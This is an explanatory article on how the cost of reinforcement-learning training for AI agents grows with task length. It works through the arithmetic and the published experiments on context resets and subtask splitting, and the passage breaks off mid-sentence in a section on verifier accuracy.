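# Does splitting long tasks into subtasks change how the cost of training AI agents grows with task length?

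## Why does it cost more to train an agent on longer tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers first train the model to predict text, which is called pre-training. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they adjust its parameters based on the score for each attempt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) credits this later stage with the progress of reasoning models up to mid-2025, including higher scores on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software repair tasks.

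Training tasks have grown from single maths problems to jobs that would take a skilled person days or weeks. A longer attempt costs more to run, and the model may also learn less from each unit of computing. One proposed remedy is to split long tasks into subtasks and train on those. Whether this lowers the total cost or only shifts it elsewhere depends on how each part of the cost grows with task length.

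### How a rollout becomes an update

A language model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Its context is the text it can use when producing the next token: the instructions, its own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training (older papers say "episode"). When the rollout ends, a verifier, which may be a test suite, some other program or a second model, checks whether the result is correct and produces a numerical score called the reward.

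Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of one coding task and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A simple rule of the kind now common for language models subtracts that average, which leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then shifts the parameters so that every token in the two successes becomes slightly more likely and every token in the six failures slightly less. For G rollouts with rewards $R_i$ and average $\bar R$, the update is

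$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $a$ after the text $h$, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$. Methods of this family go by the name of policy gradients, "policy" being the field's word for whatever picks the next action.

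That formula uses one reward per rollout, however long the rollout is. If the model introduced a bug at token 2,000 and repaired it at token 9,000, both passages get the same +0.75, and it takes a large number of rollouts to average out the undeserved credit for the bug. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero even though the developer paid for all eight rollouts.

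Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, treats it as central to training for long tasks, because a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as the number of steps rises. Whole-task training means training on complete attempts at the full task, with the final result as the reward. It is the baseline for comparing any method that splits tasks.

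### Three measures of length

A task's length is called its task horizon. Chen and colleagues measure it in sequential decisions or actions and treat it as a property of the task itself. It can also be measured in tokens, which computing bills depend on. Forecasters mostly measure it by the hours or weeks a skilled person would need to do the same task.

One software project shows how much the three measures can differ. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. (Anthropic owns Bun, and all the figures are Sumner's own.) In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counts 6,502 commits, or saved batches of changes. The number of individual actions must be far higher, since each commit takes many reads, edits and reviews. The model wrote 690 million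 tokens, read 5.9 billion new ones and re-read 72 billion from a cache, where stored text costs less to process again. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work, which took eleven days with the model.

Even the length in tokens varies here by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on whether one counts only what the model wrote or also what it read. The number of actions is also an ambiguous measure of length. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak, and much of the translation went file by file across 1,448 files, so the longest chain of decisions that depended on one another was much shorter than the total number of actions.

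A second project shows more clearly that token use doesn't track human time. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, models rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Sumner's project cost around $165,000 at list prices, about 650 times as much money for roughly 9 to 75 times as much human work. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differed (Sumner had at least two reviewing copies check every change), but it shows that compute costs can't be reliably inferred from estimates of human time.

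More systematic evidence supports this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Of the tasks that experts estimated at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. Token use also varied between repeat runs of the same task. The highest-use run typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and sometimes up to thirty times as many.

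The choice of tools also affects how many tokens a task takes. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compared agents on the same problems in different programming languages and found that they used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml, a less common language, as in Python. Within each model, though, most of the variation in token use was explained by which problem the agent was solving. So tasks have something like a characteristic token length for a given model and set of tools, though it differs from what a human expert would guess.

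How fast cost grows with task length depends on whether length is measured in tokens or human time. For example, if tokens rose with the 0.8 power of human time, a cost that grows with the square of tokens would grow with only the 1.6 power of human time.

### The cost ledger

The cost of training an agent to a given success rate on a long task breaks down as follows:

**total cost = number of rollouts needed × cost per rollout + coordination + whole-task correction**

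The cost per rollout covers running the model, running the software environment it acts in, and computing the update. This cost grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, and faster once the lengthening context makes each new token more expensive to produce. The number of rollouts needed depends on how often the model succeeds and how much it learns from each result. Coordination is the cost of dividing the work, briefing whoever does each part, and joining the results. Whole-task correction is the further training or repair needed when parts that pass their own checks fail together. Both are close to zero for whole-task training, because the task isn't split.

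Sumner's project used a trained model rather than training one, but it illustrates the last two entries, coordination and correction of the whole. The coordination came before any translation began, when he spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to mapping Zig onto Rust and had other copies compile a table of how long each piece of memory should live. After the copies had translated and reviewed the files, none of the code worked. Untangling circular dependencies between modules then exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and clearing them was the correction of the whole.

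If the cost of training an agent is $C = kL^a$, where $L is the length of the task, a developer can reduce it by lowering either $k$ or $a$. The constant factor $k$ multiplies the cost equally at every length, while the scaling exponent $a$ determines how quickly the cost grows with length.

| How cost grows | Length 1 | Length 10 | Length 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exponent 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Exponent 2 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
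| Exponent 2, with a tenfold constant saving | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

At length 1, a tenfold saving under exponent 2 reduces the cost more than lowering the exponent to 1. At length 10 the two cost the same, so an experiment at that length alone could not tell them apart. At length 100, training under exponent 1 costs a tenth as much as training under exponent 2 with the tenfold saving. A budget of 10,000 units covers a length of 100 under exponent 2, about 316 with the tenfold saving, and 10,000 under exponent 1.

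A rough argument from the update formula suggests why whole-task training should have an exponent near 2. The inner sum has one term per token, and most of those terms are noise with respect to any particular skill. If the noise terms are unrelated to one another, their combined variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Averaging over rollouts divides this variance by the number of rollouts, so a task ten times as long needs ten times as many rollouts to keep the update equally precise. Each rollout also costs ten times as much, so the total cost is one hundred times as high.

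This argument is a heuristic, and its assumptions may fail. It assumes that the success rate stays the same as tasks get longer, but agents usually fail more often on longer tasks, which would make the training cost grow faster. It also assumes that the useful part of the update stays the same size. A long rollout may use the same skill many times, and the cost would then grow more slowly.

### Less feedback for the same computing

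In spring 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that on longer tasks, a model must do days of work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so under a naive policy gradient "the reward signal / FLOP goes down". (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, the basic unit of computing work.) Progress seemed fast all the same, so he made it a prize question to explain what this argument had missed.

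Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025) estimates how much information a model gets from its training signal. Ord measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model gets a correct answer for every token it predicts. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each answer provides at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates about 3 bits late in training, when the model can already guess much of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for the entire rollout.

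Ord estimates that a rollout from the reasoning models of early 2025 took 10,000 tokens or more, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition and its May 2025 successor used about 23,000. The model therefore learns less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that a rollout takes a million output tokens, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. At that length, the most a model can learn from a given amount of computing is roughly a million times lower than in pre-training.

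One bit is itself the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches 1 only at p = 0.5. At a success rate of one in ten it is 0.47, and at one in a hundred 0.08. The curve is symmetric, so a task the model passes 99 times in 100 teaches just as little.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper bounds on the information the reward provides, and that a model may fall further short of a high bound than a low one. Some bits are also more useful than others. For example, whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

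The one-bit premise also weakens when the reward is finer than pass or fail, as when a coding task earns credit for each test it passes. Ord allows for this, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score. Checking the steps along the way weakens the premise further. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on mathematics problems in which judging every reasoning step clearly beat judging only the final answer. But the experiment needed 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and no developer could collect that many again for every kind of agent task.

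Value estimates can provide intermediate signal using fewer resources. A value model is a second model that predicts the final reward of an unfinished rollout. If the estimate drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after an action, that action probably did harm, and training can penalise it specifically. A page from AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, describes an unpublished recipe for Meta's Llama models that combined checkable outcomes with a value model initialised from a strong predictor of final rewards. Value estimates are learned from past rewards, so they add little outside information, but they let training use thousands of earlier rollouts to judge single steps of the current one. The one-bit count doesn't include this use of earlier rollouts.

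In response to Patel's puzzle, the programmer Sean Goedecke suggests in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that labs may get far more out of their existing computers by fixing bugs in their training code, that people judge progress badly once models come near their own level, and that traits such as persistence can make an agent more capable without much extra computing. Fixing bugs would reduce the computing needed by a constant factor. If such reductions continued, they could hide an unfavourable exponent for years without changing it.

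So neither fast progress nor Ord's ceilings settle whether the worry is correct. Direct measurements would help, but few are public. Data is thin even on the related question of how performance rises with the amount of reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to another of Ord's essays.

### What splitting might change

A subtask is a part of a long task with its own start, end and, where possible, check. In hierarchical decomposition, an orchestrator chooses or assigns the subtasks and another level carries them out. The orchestrator may be a model or an ordinary program. A subagent is a model instance that carries out one subtask in its own context. It usually starts with a fresh context containing a brief or a summary instead of the full history of earlier work. A hand-off is whatever passes between the orchestrator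 and a subagent, or from one subtask to the next.

Splitting may lower the exponent because subtasks can stay the same length as the whole task grows. If each subtask has a fixed length s, training on one costs the same however long the whole task is, and a task of length L contains L/s of them. Even if the model has to learn each one separately, the total cost of training on the subtasks grows only in proportion to L. It grows more slowly if the same skill recurs, as when a project consists of translating one file after another.

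Separate checks also give more feedback, but how much more depends heavily on how good the model already is. If a model gets each of a task's ten independent parts right 93% of the time, it completes the whole task about 48% of the time. A single reward at the end then carries nearly one bit of information, and ten separate checks carry about 3.7 bits in total, which is a modest improvement. If the model gets each part right only half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. The single reward then carries roughly 0.011 bits, while the separate checks carry ten bits, about 900 times as much. Ord notes that training on shorter tasks the model already does well would be a poor way to avoid long rollouts.

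The opposing argument is that splitting a task adds work of its own. Someone has to divide the task well, and if the orchestrator is a model, it has to learn how. The natural reward for a good division is the success of the whole task, which is known only after every subagent has finished, so an orchestrator's rollout is as long as the original task. The orchestrator makes only L/s decisions, however. By the same heuristic as before, the number of rollouts needed grows with the number of decisions, and each rollout takes compute proportional to L, so the total grows as $L^2/s$. On this estimate, splitting reduces training compute by a constant factor of s but leaves the exponent at 2.

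Correcting the whole task can have the same effect, even if the correction costs little on short tasks. Suppose the subtasks cost $L$ in total and the correction costs $0.01L^2$, where $L$ is the task length. The correction adds a tenth to the cost of the subtasks at length 10, doubles the total at length 100, and costs ten times as much as the subtasks at length 1,000. The total eventually grows as fast as its fastest-growing part, so a low subtask cost tells us little about the cost of long tasks until we measure how the other costs grow.

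*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools had returned raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. Starting a subtask with a fresh context could raise costs in the same way if the context leaves out information the agent needs.

Undivided training keeps one agent on the whole task. It can still use a curriculum, which starts with short or easy tasks and moves to longer or harder ones, or compaction, which replaces the agent's long history with a summary so that it can continue the same task. If these methods save as much as splitting does, the savings come from shorter contexts or better-ordered practice rather than from splitting itself.

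Finally, a developer can split tasks during training or only at deployment. If the split happens during training, subagents produce rollouts of subtasks, and training uses their rewards to update the model's parameters. The Bun translation was split only at deployment. Sumner divided the work among copies of a model that Anthropic had already trained, and gave the reviewing copies separate contexts containing only the proposed changes. None of this updated the model's parameters, so his figures cover the cost of completing one long task in pieces, but not the cost of training the model.

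Splitting tasks at deployment can still reduce training costs. The harness is the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools, memory and subagents. If it lets a model complete tasks much longer than any it trained on, the developer may never need to pay for rollouts of that length. Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much of an agent's long-task ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is still an open problem.

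## How much compute does a fresh context save in each attempt?

The compute used per rollout is the easiest part of the training cost to work out, because it follows from how a language model computes. The exponent near 2 came from a heuristic in which this compute is proportional to the number of tokens, which is roughly true only of short rollouts. A fresh context removes the extra compute that builds up in long ones.

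### The cost of one rollout

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, and passes the list through $n$ layers. In a dense transformer, every token goes through all the weights. A standard layer has about $12d^2$ weights, and each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the weights account for about $24nd^2$ FLOPs per token across all $n$ layers.

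The rest of the cost is attention, the operation through which a token draws on earlier text. For every earlier token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process the token at position $t$, the model compares it with $t$ keys and then adds up $t$ values, weighted by how well their keys matched. This takes about $4ndt$ FLOPs, which grows with the position. Summed over a rollout of $T$ tokens, the two parts come to

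$$C(T) = 24nd^2T + 2ndT^2 = 24nd^2T\left(1+\frac{T}{12d}\right)$$

Here $T$ counts everything in the context, including tool results. Computing the update multiplies both terms by about the same factor, so the expression in brackets stays about the same.

The two terms are equal when $T = 12d$, which is about 98,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. This length is shorter for models that use only some of their weights for each token, and longer for attention designs that need less compute. The table compares one long context with a series of contexts of 100,000 tokens each, at width 8,192. Its unit is the compute the weights use to process one million tokens.

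| Tokens in the rollout | One context | Contexts of 100,000 tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,027 | 20.2 |

Resetting the context cuts compute by a factor of 5.5 at one million tokens and about 50 at ten million. With a fixed segment length $s$, the total is $24nd^2T(1+s/12d)$, which is linear in $T$, so the exponent of compute per rollout falls from nearly 2 to 1. If the number of rollouts needed also grows in proportion to length, as in the heuristic, the exponent for whole-task training approaches 3 in one ever-longer context and is 2 with resets.

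Total compute grows at least linearly with the number of tokens, however short the segments are. Each token still has to go through the weights once, so the one-million-token rollout takes at least 1 unit of compute. A developer can use less only by leaving some segments out, for example by training on the early part of a task and never running the rest.

Very short segments also waste compute, because each new context must begin with an account of the earlier work. If that account takes 5,000 tokens, ten segments of 100,000 new tokens use about 2.2 units of compute, a hundred segments of 10,000 use 1.7, and a thousand segments of 1,000 use 6.4. In the last case, most of the tokens the model reads are repeated accounts of earlier work. A segment length of about 23,000 tokens uses the least compute in this example.

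An account that has to grow with the task would be a more serious problem. If its length is 1% of all earlier work, it adds little to a rollout of a million tokens. But over 100 million tokens, in segments of 100,000, the model would read about 500 million tokens of accounts, five times as much as the work itself. Total compute would then grow quadratically with task length again. A reset makes this growth linear only if the model can continue from an account of bounded size.

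### Memory, caching and waiting

Besides using FLOPs, a long context takes up memory on the GPUs, the processors that run the model, because its keys and values stay there for as long as the context is in use. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) estimates that one million tokens would fill an H100, a large Nvidia GPU, even for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. As rollouts get longer, a GPU can therefore run fewer of them at once, and it produces fewer tokens per second in total. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives that this speed is inversely proportional to length. Generation time then grows with the square of the length, even for a model whose attention takes up a small share of the FLOPs. With contexts of fixed size, both memory use and speed stay constant.

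The formula for $C(T)$ also assumes prefix caching, which means keeping the keys and values of earlier text between actions. Without it, an agent that takes 100 actions of 10,000 tokens each would process about 50 million tokens instead of one million, because it would have to reprocess the whole history at every action. The Bun translation read 72 billion tokens from a cache instead of reprocessing them. A new context can reuse the cache only where its opening text is identical to stored text, such as a shared set of instructions, so a new summary has to be processed from scratch. Any comparison with a single-context agent that lacks prefix caching will exaggerate the compute saved by resets.

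Slow rollouts add waiting time. In the simplest arrangement, developers run a batch of rollouts and compute the update when the last one finishes. If each GPU runs one rollout, and the average rollout takes one hour while the slowest takes four, the GPUs sit idle three-quarters of the time on average. Resetting the context makes each token faster to produce, but the segments of a rollout still have to run one after another. Asynchronous training reduces the waiting more than resetting the context does, because it computes updates from finished rollouts while others continue. However, the slow rollouts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

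### Resetting the context within one line of reasoning

Aghajohari and colleagues tested Delethink, which is about the simplest context reset possible. A model reasons about a maths problem for about 8,000 tokens. Delethink then deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or hits a limit. Delethink doesn't divide the problem into subtasks, and one reward for the final answer applies to every chunk of reasoning.

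Delethink carries over half of each context, so nearly every token goes through the weights twice. By the formula above, it needs fewer FLOPs than one long context only when the rollout is longer than $12d$ plus twice the chunk length. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiments, whose width is 1,536, the formula gives a break-even point of about 35,000 tokens and predicts a 19-fold saving at one million. The paper's more exact count gives about 30,000 tokens and a 17-fold saving, so the formula is a decent guide. With the same chunk size, a model of width 8,192 would break even only at about 115,000 tokens and save about fivefold at one million. Large models would therefore save proportionally less than small ones at the same length.

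The main experiment did measure training time. Aghajohari and colleagues trained the model for 1,000 steps with each method, allowing up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning. A step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 with a single context, a saving of 13%. Generation time fell from 170 seconds to 130 because of the smaller memory load, while update time rose from 70 seconds to 80 because of the repeated tokens. Delethink matched or slightly beat the single-context method on maths competitions. In the abstract of the conference version, Aghajohari and colleagues say Delethink reasons 40% faster with 70% less memory. That is a fair description of generation, but the gain for the whole training step was smaller.

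The best-known estimate in "The Markovian Thinker" is that training at an average of about 96,000 tokens of reasoning would take 27 H100-months in one context and 7 with Delethink. The estimate comes from timing single steps at that length and multiplying by the number of steps, because the full single-context run would have needed too much compute. It therefore compares equal numbers of steps and assumes that both methods learn equally well from them. The ratio of nearly four is higher than the FLOP saving of about 2.2 times that the formula gives at that length, most likely because memory slows down generation in long contexts.

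Delethink was also trained with a limit of 96,000 tokens, starting from the earlier model and continuing for 150 steps. It solved 49% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. This shows the method can run at that length, but there is no single-context result to compare it with.

Chunk size had a lower limit in practice too. At the same total budget, chunks of 4,000 tokens did slightly worse than chunks of 8,000, and chunks of 2,000 did clearly worse. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried to break the method with crosswords, where the model has to remember every word it has already filled in, so the necessary summary grows with the work done. Larger models not trained in Delethink stayed competitive, but losing earlier words hurt their results.

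### Training on three turns and running thirty-two

Delethink still runs every training rollout to its full length, so the compute it needs grows at least linearly with that length. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses less than this linear minimum by leaving most of the long attempt out of training.

In their loop, the model first reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and usually reaches an answer. It then summarizes the new reasoning and the previous summary in one or two paragraphs. The next turn starts in a fresh context that holds only the instructions, the problem and the summary. The model may check the earlier answer, refine the same approach or try a different one (checking was the most common in their sample). Twelve turns allow up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning, and thirty-two turns allow up to 512,000.

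Each training step runs only three turns of the loop per problem. The training program picks two of the resulting summaries, and the model makes eight new attempts from each, none longer than 16,000 tokens. Each attempt earns a reward for its own answer, and the update compares the eight attempts that started from the same summary. Wu and colleagues don't train the model to write summaries. When they tried to, results got worse, which they attribute to credit assignment, because a good summary earns no reward if the problem is too hard to solve in the next turn.

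Training on three turns would teach the model little about the summaries it receives on turn ten. To address this, a replay buffer stores summaries from earlier training. From the second pass through the data onwards, the loop starts from a stored summary instead of from scratch, so each pass reaches up to three turns deeper without repeating the earlier turns. The second stage of training with the buffer raised the score on the 2025 AIME by 9.4 percentage points at a budget of 192,000 tokens, compared with about 4 points without the buffer. At 16,000 tokens, where later turns aren't used, the second stage with the buffer added only 2.7 points.

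The headline result comes from the November 2025 round of HMMT, a student maths competition with 30 problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 40% at 16,000 tokens before this training. After training, with the loop and 512,000 tokens, it scored nearly 70%. A good part of this gain needed no training at all:

| Model and method on HMMT | Reasoning budget | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, one context | 16,000 | 39.8% |
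| Original model, with the loop | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Standard training at 32,000 tokens, one context | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Standard training at 32,000 tokens, with the loop | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Reasoning Cache training, with the loop | 192,000 | 66.3% |

Using the loop at deployment accounts for about 17 of the 26.5 points between the first row and the last. Training for the loop adds the other 10 or so, and beats standard training by 6 points even when both models use the loop. Another model of the same size, which its developers had specialised for long reasoning in one context, scored 62.5% on HMMT with about 81,000 tokens. It also beat the Reasoning Cache model on the 2025 AIME, by 81.3% to 74.9%. Long contexts are therefore still competitive at this scale, at least when someone has already done the training.

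Wu and colleagues compare the training compute of the two approaches in an appendix. Let $B$ be the number of problems in a step, $K$ the number of attempts per group, $H$ the token limit of one turn and $M$ the number of turns in the full-length task. Counting attention only, and leaving out a common constant, one training step costs

$$\text{one context: } B\,K\,M^2H^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Reasoning Cache: } B\,(3+2K)\,H^2$$

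for three turns and two summaries per problem. With $K=8$ and $M=12$, the single context costs 1,152 units per problem and Reasoning Cache 19, which is 61 times less. (The ratio printed at the end of their derivation multiplies the 3 by the $2K$ where the line before adds them, which would make the saving only 24-fold. The sum fits the procedure they describe.)

These formulas overstate the saving because they leave out computation with the weights, which accounts for most of the compute in short contexts. Including it shrinks the 61-fold saving at width 8,192 to about 13-fold. The saving would still grow with task length, since $M$ doesn't appear in the Reasoning Cache formula. In theory, the exponent for one training step is zero.

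Such an exponent is possible only because the later turns never run in that step. If the model has to practise every turn it will later use, training with the replay buffer takes more passes through the data for longer tasks. At three turns per pass, reaching turn 32 takes about eleven passes, and compute again grows linearly with task length. Whether compute can grow more slowly than that depends on how well practice on early turns carries over to later ones. The rise in scores up to 512,000 tokens is evidence that it does, for problems of this kind.

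Wu and colleagues measured only generation speed outside training, so none of the training savings in the appendix are measurements. As the budget grew, generation speed stayed constant with the loop and fell quickly in a single context. The comparison used two different models of the same size. Their implementation made every rollout in a batch wait for the slowest one at each turn, so a better implementation would probably be faster.

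In Reasoning Cache, the same model works on the whole problem on every turn, with the same check on the final answer and no orchestrator to assign subtasks. The saving in compute per attempt therefore comes from resetting the context. Splitting a task into subtasks doesn't add to this saving by itself, but it gives the same saving if each subtask starts in a fresh context.

The method relies on each turn producing a complete, checkable answer, which many agent tasks don't allow. A maths problem can be answered within 16,000 tokens, so every turn can be a full attempt with its own reward. An agent that spends a week rebuilding a program has nothing comparable to submit after its first turn. Its developer must either find a way to check partial work, which well-chosen subtasks might provide, or run all the turns before giving any reward. Wu and colleagues also expect the loop to work poorly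 on problems that require searching through many possibilities, because a short summary can't list everything the model has already ruled out.

### When the segments are subtasks

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, both reset the context and divide the task into subtasks. Their agent works in a main thread and can open a branch for a subtask, such as searching for a fact or exploring a code repository. When the branch is done, the agent returns a short message to the main thread, and the branch's intermediate steps disappear from its context. The main thread's keys and values stay in the cache, so the agent doesn't have to read the main thread again when it returns from a branch.

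The agent has an active context of 32,768 tokens and can open up to ten branches, which allows about 327,000 tokens in total. Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model in one context of 327,000 tokens. They also trained a version that has no subtasks and replaces its history with a summary whenever the context fills up. They tested all three on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and on SWE-bench Verified.

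| Agent after reinforcement learning | Active context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One context | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summary when full | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, same training method | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with extra penalties | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The penalties in the last row discourage heavy work in the main thread, straying from the assigned subtask and failed tool calls. With the same training method, folding beats plain summaries by 4 points on BrowseComp-Plus (six questions out of 150) and by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Subtask boundaries may well be better places to cut the context than the points where it fills up. But this is a gain in accuracy. Both agents had the same context limit and total allowance, so the branches did not lower the maximum compute.

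A tenfold smaller active context reduces compute by less than tenfold. At width 8,192, a rollout that used the full 327,000 tokens would take at most about 3.3 times as much compute in one context as in segments of 32,768, because the weights require the same compute in both. The folding agent also learned to use more tokens, which offsets part of the saving. On the hardest research questions, its output grew during training from about 100,000 to over 160,000 tokens per rollout. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 96.5 tool calls per task, compared with 55.4 for the single-context agent. The extra work may be why it scored better, but it adds to the compute per attempt even though each token takes less.

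Sun and colleagues recorded training time only as the average duration of a step, which was longer for the single-context agent. They don't report total compute, and because they trained asynchronously, their figure for rollout time covers only the main thread. They trained all the agents on the same data with the same settings, so we can't tell from the comparison how much compute each would need to reach the same score.

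A version of the agent that ran several branches in parallel read more web pages (110 per question instead of 80) but scored about the same, 61.3%. Running branches in parallel could shorten the wait for slow rollouts, but it doesn't save compute, and here the agent seems to have used compute on pages it didn't need.

### What folding does to the update

Resets complicate the other half of a training step, in which the training program computes the probability of every token. An ordinary rollout needs only one pass, because each token's context is all the text before it. Once a summary replaces part of the history, different turns have different contexts, and each distinct context needs its own pass.

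In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) reduce this compute by training on a random sample of turns. Their 7-billion-parameter search agent performed about as well when trained on half of the turns in each rollout as when trained on all of them. Across five web benchmarks, its scores with sampling ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.5 points worse. Sampling reduces the compute for the update by a constant factor, at most about two if the turns are similar in length. The agent must still run every turn, so the rollout takes as much compute as before.

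FoldAct comes with direct measurements of training time and memory, on 16 Nvidia L20 GPUs:

| Training method | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full history at every turn | 4,847 s | over 441 GB (ran out) |
| Half the turns, with consistency term | 934 s | 406 GB |
| Half the turns, without it | 98 s | 85 GB |

Shao and colleagues report a 5.19-fold speedup from the first row to the second. Their baseline, however, reprocesses the complete history at every turn. Prefix caching avoids this repeated work during generation, and a single training pass avoids it in the update, so the speedup can't be used to estimate how much folding saves over ordinary training in one context.

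The difference between the last two rows is more informative. The fastest version's output became repetitive after about 50 steps, and its training collapsed at step 173. Shao and colleagues trace this to a feedback loop in which the model writes the summaries it later reads, so each update also changes its future inputs, and bad summaries lead to worse ones. Training stayed stable when they added a consistency term, which keeps the model's predictions from the summary close to its predictions from the full history.

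To compute that term, though, the model has to read the full history. This takes up about nine-tenths of the time per step, needs nearly five times the memory, and brings back the quadratic attention compute that folding had removed. Sun and colleagues trained their agent without such a term and reported no collapse, but they stopped after 50 steps. If longer training runs need the term, the compute for a folded rollout would still grow linearly with task length, but the compute for the update that follows would grow faster than linearly.

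## Does splitting a task reduce the number of attempts needed to learn it?

Developers can reduce the compute each attempt takes by resetting the context, without defining any subtasks. So if splitting itself reduces training compute, most of the reduction must come from needing fewer attempts. Subtasks with their own checks could lower that number a lot, because a model that can't yet finish a long task may already be able to finish parts of it.

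### The wait for a first success

Suppose a task takes 50 actions, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and a single wrong action ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%, so it needs about 194 attempts on average, or 9,700 actions, to succeed once. The model can't learn anything from a reward for the final result until it first succeeds.

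The same task can instead be split into five subtasks of ten actions each. A verifier checks every subtask, and the model starts each one with all the earlier work correct. Each attempt at a subtask succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so a subtask takes 2.9 attempts on average. The five subtasks together take about 143 actions, 68 times fewer than the unsplit task.

For a task of $L$ actions, subtasks of $s$ actions and a success probability of $p$ per action, the expected number of actions for one success is

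$$\text{whole task: } L\,p^{-L} \qquad\qquad \text{checked subtasks: } L\,p^{-s}$$

| Success per action | Task length | Actions, whole task | Actions, ten-action subtasks | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50 | 9,700 | 143 | 68 |
| 95% | 50 | 650 | 84 | 7.8 |
| 99% | 50 | 83 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 500 | 76,100 | 553 | 138 |

When each action succeeds 99% of the time, splitting a task of 50 actions gains almost nothing, but the gain returns for a task of 500 actions. If $p$ stays fixed, the number of actions needed to complete the whole task once, including failed attempts, grows exponentially with task length, so no scaling exponent can describe it. With subtasks, that number grows in proportion to length.

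However, training raises $p$, and the developer can choose tasks that the model sometimes completes. If the model completes the whole task with probability $q$, the ratio in the last column equals $q^{-(1-s/L)}$, which is less than $1/q$. If $q$ is one half, splitting can at most halve the number of actions per success, however long the task is. The exponential gain exists only while the model almost never finishes the whole task. A curriculum can also get a model past that stage, as *h1* (2025) proves for a simplified model of long tasks.

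### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 9,700 actions includes everything the model does after its first mistake. If the attempt stopped at the first mistake, a whole-task success would take about 1,930 actions and the subtasks about 93, a ratio of 21. But this would require detecting each mistake as it happened, which is more demanding than checking at the end of each subtask.

The verifier also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts one in ten of the wrong results it checks. If the agent gets each action right 90% of the time, about 16% of the accepted subtasks are wrong, and all five parts of the task are right only 42% of the time. With fifty subtasks, all of them are right about once in 5,200 tries. Even with a small rate of false passes, the chance that the finished work is correct falls exponentially with the number of subtasks, although the number of attempts at each part no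 longer grows exponentially.

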